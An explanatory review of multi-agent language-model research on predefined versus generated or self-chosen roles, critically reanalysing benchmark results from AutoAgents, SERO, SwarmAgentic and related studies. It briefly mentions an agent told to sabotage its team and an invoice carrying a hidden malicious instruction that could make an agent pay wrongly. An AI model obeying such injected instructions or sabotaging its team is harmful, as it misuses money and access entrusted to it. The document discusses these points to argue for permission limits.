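Two more agents then review the draft. The Agent Observer looks for incomplete specifications, duplicate roles, missing roles and agents that don't suit the task. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps are enough to finish the task. The Planner revises its draft after each review, for up to three rounds.

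A fourth agent, the Action Observer, manages the work. It assigns each step, passes on the relevant earlier results and checks progress. An agent working alone plans its step, carries it out and reviews the result, repeating this up to five times. If a step needs several agents, they take turns and read one another's output until they agree or reach the limit.

The Action Observer can add a step that the plan lacks, but its prompt requires it to assign that step to an existing role. AutoAgents therefore fits the team to the task before work begins, then keeps that team for the whole run. If a trading-bot project turned out to need a statistician halfway through, an agent already on the team would have to do the work.

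Much of the system is also predefined. Chen and colleagues wrote the prompts for the Planner and the three observers. The Planner's prompt forbids creating new tools, and every team must include a language expert, who writes the final answer.

### What the AutoAgents tests measured

In the main test, the system had to write a short story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions. One story had to be set in the world of *The Lion King* and mention the date of the first Moon landing and the guitarist who burned his instrument at a 1967 festival. The score was the share of questions whose correct answers appeared in the story, so it didn't measure the quality of the writing.

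| Method | Five questions per story | Ten questions per story |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| SPP, one model playing several personas | 79.9% | 84.7% |
| AutoAgents | 82.0% | 85.3% |

Each column covers 100 stories. With five questions per story, AutoAgents included about 37 more correct answers out of 500 than the plain prompt, but only about ten more than SPP. With ten questions per story, its lead over SPP was six answers out of 1,000. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without separate agents.

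All the methods, including the plain prompt, used GPT-4, so the generated experts added no knowledge. Their advantage may have come from answering the questions in a separate step before writing the story. In the *Lion King* example, a historical facts expert listed the five answers and a storytelling expert then used them. The language expert reviewed the story twice without changing it.

Chen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using only 20 stories with 100 trivia questions in total. The full system scored 90% and the version without the two drafting observers scored 87%, a difference of three answers.

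The observers' influence is clearest in a request for a Tetris game in Python. The Planner created only programmers without their feedback, but added experts in game design, interface design and testing when it had that feedback. This suggests a separate review can identify a role the first draft missed. But this is only one example, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether the larger team produced a better game.

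On 80 open-ended questions, human judges preferred AutoAgents' answers to those of GPT-4 alone 62.5% of the time, and a model judge preferred them 76.3% of the time. AutoAgents' team of agents made many more model calls than GPT-4 alone. In the one published side-by-side example, on vaccination, AutoAgents' answer was also much longer than GPT-4's, which may have influenced the judges.

None of these experiments includes a team with fixed roles. Chen and colleagues list CAMEL and MetaGPT in a table of features but give no benchmark scores for them, even in the appendices. The results support using AutoAgents over a plain prompt for trivia stories, but they don't show that its generated roles are better than a sensible fixed team, such as a researcher, a writer and an editor. The MetaGen test with a fixed set of roles is closer to that comparison, and the advantage of new roles there was small.

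### Keeping a role change only if it passes checks

Generated roles can also make a team worse. A new role may duplicate an old one, or a change may remove the only agent that puts answers in the required format. *Roles with Rails* presents SERO, a system that changes its collection of roles only when the new version passes a set of checks and scores better.

Each role has a card with its prompt, area of expertise, message format and type, such as specialist or checker. A label on the card can protect the role from removal. Every change must satisfy five conditions.

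| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Capability | At least one role remains for each required area of expertise |
| Communication | Agents can exchange messages without forming a loop |
| Validation | A place remains for a checker when answers may need repair |
| Aggregation | A protected role always writes the final answer |
| Output | The answer has the format that the scoring software expects |

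SERO makes these changes while training on 20 to 40 practice tasks per benchmark. It first runs the current team on a task and records the score. A small trained network, the controller, then decides whether to add a role, remove one or do nothing. If it adds a role, a language model writes the card. SERO runs the new version on the same task and calculates

R = score after the change − score before the change

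If the change meets the five conditions and R is positive, SERO normally keeps it. Otherwise, it restores the old version. After training, the collection of roles stays fixed, and SERO selects a small team from it for each new question. SERO therefore adapts to a type of task, while AutoAgents adapts to each individual task.

SERO selects roles partly by their relevance to the question and partly by their credit, a record of how much they helped in the past. To measure credit, SERO sometimes reruns a task without one role and records how much the score falls.

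The main comparison is with a frozen version that starts with the same roles but isn't trained. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Frozen roles | SERO | Roles added or removed in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalPlan (planning), partly correct | 70.0% | 80.7% | None |
| NaturalPlan, fully correct | 43.9% | 56.8% | None |
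| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 10 added, 1 removed |
| TableBench (questions about tables) | 61.6% | 63.5% | 9 added, 1 removed |

On NaturalPlan, SERO gained 11 to 13 percentage points without adding or removing any roles, so the improvement likely came from credit, which changed how SERO selected existing roles. In a test on one training run, removing credit lowered the share of fully correct plans from 57.3% to 44.1%, almost exactly the frozen version's score.

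Keeping credit but preventing role changes lowered scores much less, by 0.3 points on OlympiadBench, 1.5 on TableBench and about 1.1 on both NaturalPlan measures. SERO made no role changes on NaturalPlan in that run, so the drop there must have another cause, such as random variation. The drops on the other two benchmarks are similar in size to that one, so they are not good evidence that the new roles helped.

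The larger gain on OlympiadBench is also uncertain. The frozen version's scores ranged from 41.4% to 62.4% across the three runs, and the lowest score accounts for much of the gap.

With Qwen3-8B on TableBench, SERO finished its three training runs with 14 added roles in total, but no team included any of them during the final test. SERO's average score was still 1.4 points higher than the frozen version's.

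The ten initial roles for NaturalPlan already included specialists in trips, calendars and meetings, the benchmark's three types of task, so these results don't show that adding roles is useless. A proper test of skill gaps would remove the calendar specialists and then measure how often SERO replaced them.

There is better evidence for the checks, which suggests that unchecked changes are risky, though not always harmful. Another baseline made random changes and kept them even if the score fell. In one run with Qwen3-8B, only 0.6% of its plans were fully correct, compared with 13.7% for the frozen version. In the other two runs, it did slightly better than the frozen version.

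During the final tests, SERO used an average of 6.3 calls and 7,485 tokens per question, compared with one call and 1,212 tokens for a single agent reasoning step by step. These figures exclude training. With Gemini, NaturalPlan training involved up to ten passes over 30 tasks, with up to two runs per task in each pass, for a total of as many as 600 team runs, not counting those used to measure credit. As with OneFlow's search, this extra computation is worthwhile only if many similar tasks follow, and *Roles with Rails* acknowledges that it doesn't fully account for the resources used in training.

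### Searching for a team by its failures

*SwarmAgentic* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also used scores to improve a team, but started without hand-written roles. The system took a task description and a scoring rule, created five candidate teams and revised them over ten rounds. In each round, a model used each team's errors to look for faults such as a missing agent, an unclear instruction or an unnecessary step. It then rewrote the team, drawing on that team's best earlier version and the best team found so far.

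On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark with budgets and other constraints, the final team satisfied every requirement in 32.2% of cases with GPT-4o, compared with 2.2% for a single direct answer and 8.9% for the best rival system.

The search is a useful example of discovering missing duties. Success first rose to 11% when the system added a quality assurance specialist and a step for checking accommodation. It reached 22% with a new agent that checked the budget and the traveller's preferences. Finally, rewriting the quality assurance specialist's instructions to enforce the budget raised success to 33%, as large a gain as adding the new agent had produced.

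In a smaller test on 20 creative-writing tasks, the full system scored 8.8 out of 10. The score fell to 7.3 when the system couldn't change the agents and to 6.7 when it couldn't change the order and content of the steps. Changing the steps therefore seems to matter at least as much as changing the roles.

The search uses scores on practice tasks, rather than a designer's guess, to decide which roles are necessary. But it still produces a team of predefined roles, so a new task can need skills that no role covers.

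### Helpers and skills in current products

Coding products can change agents' instructions during a run without a separate system for designing teams. When a lead agent in OpenAI's Codex gives work to a helper, the assignment acts as a temporary role prompt. For the invoice task, the lead agent could tell one helper to investigate currency conversion and report the rules it finds, without creating a permanent currency specialist role.

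This arrangement avoids one of AutoAgents' limits, because the lead agent can start a helper when a new need emerges during the work. But if the assignment omits an important fact, the helper may do a good job on the wrong task. Lyu and colleagues found little benefit from helpers at equal cost, so being able to create them doesn't justify using them for every task.

Loadable skills, like those Liu and colleagues studied, change an agent's instructions without creating another agent. A skill file on currencies could fill the gap in the programmer's role while the programmer keeps its conversation and tools. But someone has to write the file beforehand, and the agents in Liu's study often failed to open the skills they needed.

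### Missing tools, missing knowledge and unnoticed gaps

A new role can't provide a tool that the system lacks. AutoAgents' Planner could create an invoice photography expert but could only give that expert tools from the existing list. SERO's role cards don't include tools, and *Roles with Rails* tested only text-based tasks.

New roles built on the same model also share its knowledge, though they can still help it retrieve or organise that knowledge, as the trivia results suggest. Choosing among different models can help when one of them can answer the question. But no assignment of roles can solve a question that is beyond all the available models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their debate method.

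It is often harder to recognise that a team lacks a skill than to add a role for it. AutoAgents relies on its Planner and observers to predict which roles a task will need before work starts. MetaGen changes roles when a check fails, while SERO and SwarmAgentic change them based on scores. A missing skill goes undetected if it doesn't affect any of these predictions, checks or scores.

In the earlier trading bot example, the program chose the thresholds and measured their profit on the same two years of prices. If MetaGen's checks cover only whether the program runs and reports a profit, the attempt passes. MetaGen would then save any effective new roles from that run for later use, even though nobody had tested for overfitting.

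A scoring rule could even lead SERO to reject the right role. Suppose the score is the profit over those same two years. If a new statistician set aside some of the prices for testing, thresholds chosen from the rest would probably earn less over the full two years than thresholds chosen to maximise profit over that whole period. SERO would then reject the statistician because of the lower score.

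## Letting agents choose their own roles

In AutoAgents, MetaGen and SERO, a planner or controller decides which roles a team has. Letting agents choose their own roles instead could help when new needs emerge partway through a task. For example, an agent reading the invoice program might be the first to notice that it adds francs to euros, and could take on the currency conversion without waiting for a coordinator.

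### What each agent sees before it chooses

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina compared four main ways of deciding agents' roles, which differ in what an agent can read before it starts work.

| Protocol | What an agent sees first | Who chooses its role | Model calls for N agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role and phase assigned to it | One coordinating agent | N + 1 |
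| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | The agent, when its turn comes | N |
| Broadcast | The roles that all the others intend to take | The agent, which may revise its first choice | 2N |
| Shared | A record of roles from previous tasks | The agent, at the same time as the others | N |

Suppose the invoice team had three agents and no roles. Under Sequential, the first might write the program, the second might read it and add currency conversion, and the third might see that both jobs are done and test the result. An agent with nothing to add may abstain. Under Broadcast, two agents might both announce that they will handle currencies, then both switch to testing because their plans clash. Under Shared, each agent has a record of who did what on last month's invoices but can't see what the others are doing now, so all three might write the same program.

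### Agents in order against a coordinator

The main comparison used tasks that span at least three subjects and take 10 to 20 steps, such as planning a company's move to stricter network security. A separate model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. A smaller pilot also included harder tasks with conflicting interests and incomplete information.

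| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Main test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

With Claude, Sequential's 14% lead is about 1.7 points out of 16. Sequential also led with DeepSeek v3.2, by 0.829 to 0.738, and with GLM-5, by 0.800 to 0.713. All three differences were statistically significant.

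Both protocols set roles after the task is known, so none of this tests predefined roles. The coordinator reads each task and assigns roles for it, much as AutoAgents' Planner does.

The comparison also changes two things at once. Sequential agents choose their own roles and read the finished work of earlier agents. The coordinator's agents are assigned roles, and they can't read earlier work because they all work in parallel. A third team, with roles from the coordinator but working in order and reading earlier output, would have separated the two effects. The pilot suggests that reading earlier work matters more than choosing roles, because agents also chose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, and both protocols did clearly worse than the coordinator. Dochkina likewise attributes Sequential's success to the information agents receive, and Shared's poor result to duplicated roles.

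Exchanging intentions sometimes works better than it did under Broadcast. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 cases in which agents running on the same model had conflicting goals. The agents exchanged rankings of the goals, then each decided separately how to resolve the conflict. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time. Ranking a fixed list of goals is much easier than inventing a role for an open-ended task, which may explain the difference.

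### The smaller test of fixed roles

Dochkina did compare free choice with fixed roles directly, using eight agents and two models.

| Model | Fixed roles | Self-chosen roles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.594 | +3.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.574 | 0.519 | −9.6% |

Claude gains about a third of a point out of 16, and GLM-5 loses nearly one point. The paper gives no significance test for either result. It also doesn't describe the fixed roles or say who wrote them, which matters because a team with badly chosen roles would be easy to beat. This comparison is the relevant one for systems like MetaGPT, and it doesn't support the paper's advice to stop assigning roles in advance.

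The scoring is also doubtful because the tasks are synthetic and have no known answers, so a judge can reward a plan that reads well but wouldn't work. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may prefer longer responses. In another experiment, with 32 agents in fixed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.357. Dochkina explains these results by arguing that strong reasoning models benefit most from the freedom to organise themselves. But if fixed roles held Claude back that much, removing them should probably have raised its score by more than 3.5%.

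Dochkina also did not compare the teams with a single agent. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic only matched a single agent, even when given two to three times as much computation.

### The proposed capability threshold

Dochkina infers from the opposite results for Claude and GLM-5 that agents need fixed roles unless their model is above a certain threshold of ability, in which case they do better when they choose their own. To be above the threshold, a model must be able to judge its own competence, reason through many steps and follow the protocol precisely.

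The idea is plausible, since an agent that misjudges its abilities will choose badly. But results from two models aren't enough to locate a threshold, and the models differ in many ways besides capability. The paper also counts GLM-5 among the strong models when it does better under Sequential than with a coordinator, but places it below the threshold when it does better with fixed roles. A more cautious reading is that GLM-5 can choose a useful role after reading what others have done, but not in the looser arrangement of the second test.

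The evidence about abstention is also inconsistent. Claude abstained voluntarily 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. Dochkina takes this as a sign that Claude judges its own competence better, but elsewhere in the paper describes models below the threshold as abstaining too much.

However, Kim and colleagues estimated a threshold above which extra agents stop helping. If that threshold and the one for choosing roles both hold, a model good enough to choose its own role may often be good enough to do the task alone.

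### Removing roles and changing nothing else

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of what role prompts do. One team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer. In the other team, all three agents had the same prompt, which told them to continue the work and give their current best answer. Both teams had the same speaking order, limit on model calls and evaluator. The study used three open models on competition mathematics and two of them on science problems as well.

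Without role prompts, the agents largely stopped dividing the work, probably in part because the shared prompt included an instruction for each agent to give an answer. Their first submitted answers were no less accurate than those of the team with roles, so the test detected no gain from dividing the work in these settings.

An evaluator that knew the correct solution could reject a submission and give a hint. After a rejection, the role-free team recovered more often than the team with predefined roles, with every model and benchmark. Yang and colleagues traced this to the reviewer's power to withhold approval. A cautious reviewer submitted fewer answers, so its team received less feedback. When the researchers kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every cycle, that team's recovery rate with Gemma 4 rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, which was not detectably different from the role-free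 team's rate.

Few real tasks come with an evaluator that already has the answer. If submitting the invoice totals triggered payments, the reviewer's caution could be more useful than another attempt. Yang and colleagues' result still matters to anyone writing roles, because a role that seems to describe a skill may mainly determine which agent can stop the work.

### Teams that compromise with their expert

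Agents that choose their own roles must work out which of them is best at what. In their ICML paper *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams without assigned roles make good use of their best member. Four agents first answered alone, shared their answers, and then discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. A majority vote over their final answers decided the team's answer.

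The first experiments used three exercises from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness, after a crash on the Moon in one and a fire at sea in the other. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Only one agent received expert information. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture of the two. The table shows the error in the final ranking, so lower is better.

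| Exercise | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts did about as well together as one expert alone, so discussion itself did little harm. The errors came from mixing the expert's view with those of three agents who knew less. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits control temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

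A model labelled such moves in 30 conversations per exercise. In the Moon and student-president exercises, teams did worse when they compromised more and better when the other agents deferred to the expert. These are correlations, but a test of an optimised prompt gave stronger evidence. The prompt told agents to copy the expert's ranking by default, and it reduced the Moon error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test. The gap between team and expert also widened as the team grew from two agents to eight.

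Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this. They recommend explicit roles and workflows until models make better use of expertise. They base this recommendation on the failure of free discussion and didn't test a team with such roles.

### What the loss of up to 41% means

The paper's best-known figures come from a second set of experiments, which used stronger models and 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. No agent received special information in these experiments, but different models were right on different questions.

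| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the best member. "Best member" here means whichever model was right on each question, so the comparison is with the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the loss is

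(47.5 − 28) / 47.5 = 41.1%

No real model achieves that ceiling, because choosing the right member for every question requires knowing the answers. Compared with the best single model, the uninformed teams were within two percentage points on four benchmarks and about ten points behind on MATH-500. Using four models and several rounds of discussion therefore brought little or no benefit, but the loss was much smaller than 41%.

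The abstract also states that the losses occur even when the team knows who the expert is, but these percentages come from teams that didn't know. Informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Their losses against the ceiling, recalculated from the published scores, range from 3.7% to 24.2%.

### Recognising expertise and using it

A team can fail to identify its expert, or identify the expert but fail to follow the advice. Pappu and colleagues measure the first failure by how much the team improves when told which member is the expert, and the second by how much worse the informed team still performs than the expert.

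They conclude that using expertise is the main difficulty. The two survival exercises support this. In the Moon exercise, naming the expert gave no improvement and left a gap of about ten points of error. The benchmarks support it less clearly. Naming the expert raised the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by 9 percentage points, to 2.3 points below the ceiling, and closed more than half of the gap on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

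For these informed teams, the researchers used the correct answers to pick the expert for each question, which is help that no ordinary team would get. The optimised prompt for SimpleQA even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. In practice, a designer who assigns a fixed role must guess in advance which agent will be best, and a team that chooses its own roles must work it out from the conversation.

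One method of working it out is to treat agreement as a sign of quality. In Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents answer separately, and software converts each answer into an embedding rₙ. Agent n's contribution is its similarity to the average of all the answers:

ψₙ = cos(rₙ, r_avg)

Agents with high scores then pass their answers to similar agents with lower scores. The team thus organises its own communication but doesn't create roles. The method works if correct answers resemble one another and wrong ones differ, as happened when a small Qwen model answered one mathematics problem 100 times. Tastan and colleagues report the largest gains with weak models, which suggests that Dochkina's threshold doesn't apply to every kind of self-organisation. But a lone expert like the one in the Moon exercise, whose ranking differs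 from three worse rankings that resemble one another, would tend to score low.

Passing on facts may help agents more than passing on opinions. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested four identical Qwen3.8-27B agents on tasks where each starts with only some of the facts. When they could forward facts, they scored 0.972, versus 0.942 for a single agent with all the facts and the same budget. In one failed case, another agent's argument misled even the member that held every fact. When the agents forwarded facts instead, all four reached the right answer.

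A fixed role can ensure that a team uses its expert's judgment by giving that agent the final decision. In the earlier example of a scientist outvoted by a critic and a news author, the scientist's verdict on the program would stand. But the team would then depend on that agent. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the other agents' tendency to compromise kept the damage small, but an agent with the final decision could have done far more harm.

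### Coordinating through shared work

Agents can also divide work without discussing it, by responding to what others have built. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this stigmergy and illustrates it with ants, which follow and strengthen one another's scent trails. Similarly, one agent can add a function to a code repository, and another can find and extend it.

SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler introduced in August 2026, tests self-chosen roles with hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated world. The agents build objects and write programs to control them. The simulator then removes the agents and tests whether their creations survive disturbances the agents haven't seen. According to the summary in Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents divided into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned these roles. They found technology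 to reuse more often by looking at existing objects than through messages.

The researchers compared the shared world with the best results from a set of isolated searches, which is a reasonable way to test whether sharing helps. Agents in the shared world developed a wider and more resilient range of technology, but isolated searches remained competitive at producing the single best object. Downes (2026) quotes a passage that calls this a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Neither account mentions a team with predefined builders and caretakers, which would be the baseline for judging self-chosen roles.

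*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a smaller example. The instructions for the four agents mentioned no roles and left them to decide how to share the work. They specialised anyway, and they kept a shared memory. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting software. A helper function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs, some by each of the four agents. The team beat the game, which shows that this task didn't need assigned roles, though a team with assigned roles might have finished sooner.

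### What a fixed role protects

Fixed roles also make responsibility clear. If the invoice team has a permanent tester and a wrong total gets through, the firm knows whose instructions to examine. If the agents choose their own roles, there may be no tester. Dochkina's runs with eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and in runs with 64 agents, 54% of the role names appeared only once. A firm can't compare this month's tester with last month's if the role has disappeared or been renamed.

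A system can fix some responsibilities without fixing every agent's role. SERO, for example, always keeps a protected role that writes the final answer, whatever other roles it adds. Dochkina also proposes, so far only in theory, that people should keep control of an organisation's mission and values and approve its standards, while agents manage the details of coordination.

Predictable compute use is a weaker argument for fixed roles, because compute use depends more on the procedure than on the roles. With 16 agents, Sequential takes 16 model calls whatever roles the agents choose, while the coordinator takes 17 and Broadcast takes 32. Token use is harder to predict. On the same type of task under Sequential, Claude used about 37,000 tokens and GLM-5 about 57,000. Sequential is also slow with large teams because each agent waits for the one before it. Fixed roles can prevent some wasted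 work, such as two agents writing the same function, but they don't cap compute use unless the harness also limits calls and tokens.

The need to limit permissions is a stronger reason to fix roles in advance. Suppose the invoice team can also pay suppliers. With fixed roles, only one agent needs access to the bank account. If any agent can choose to become the payer, either all of them need that access or something must grant it during the run. Each additional agent with access could make a wrong payment because of a mistaken total or a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. Dochkina's examples are planning and review tasks, where a badly chosen role might spoil a document but wouldn't move money.

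The harness can enforce such a limit even though a role prompt can't. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the planner had to reply in a format with no field for a final answer, so it couldn't submit one regardless of its prompt or reasoning. With the strict formats, between 8% and 17% of the runs used up their retries without finishing, and overall accuracy didn't improve. That makes them a poor choice for a mathematics problem, but a firm might accept some unfinished runs if the same kind of limit kept every agent except the payer away from its bank account.
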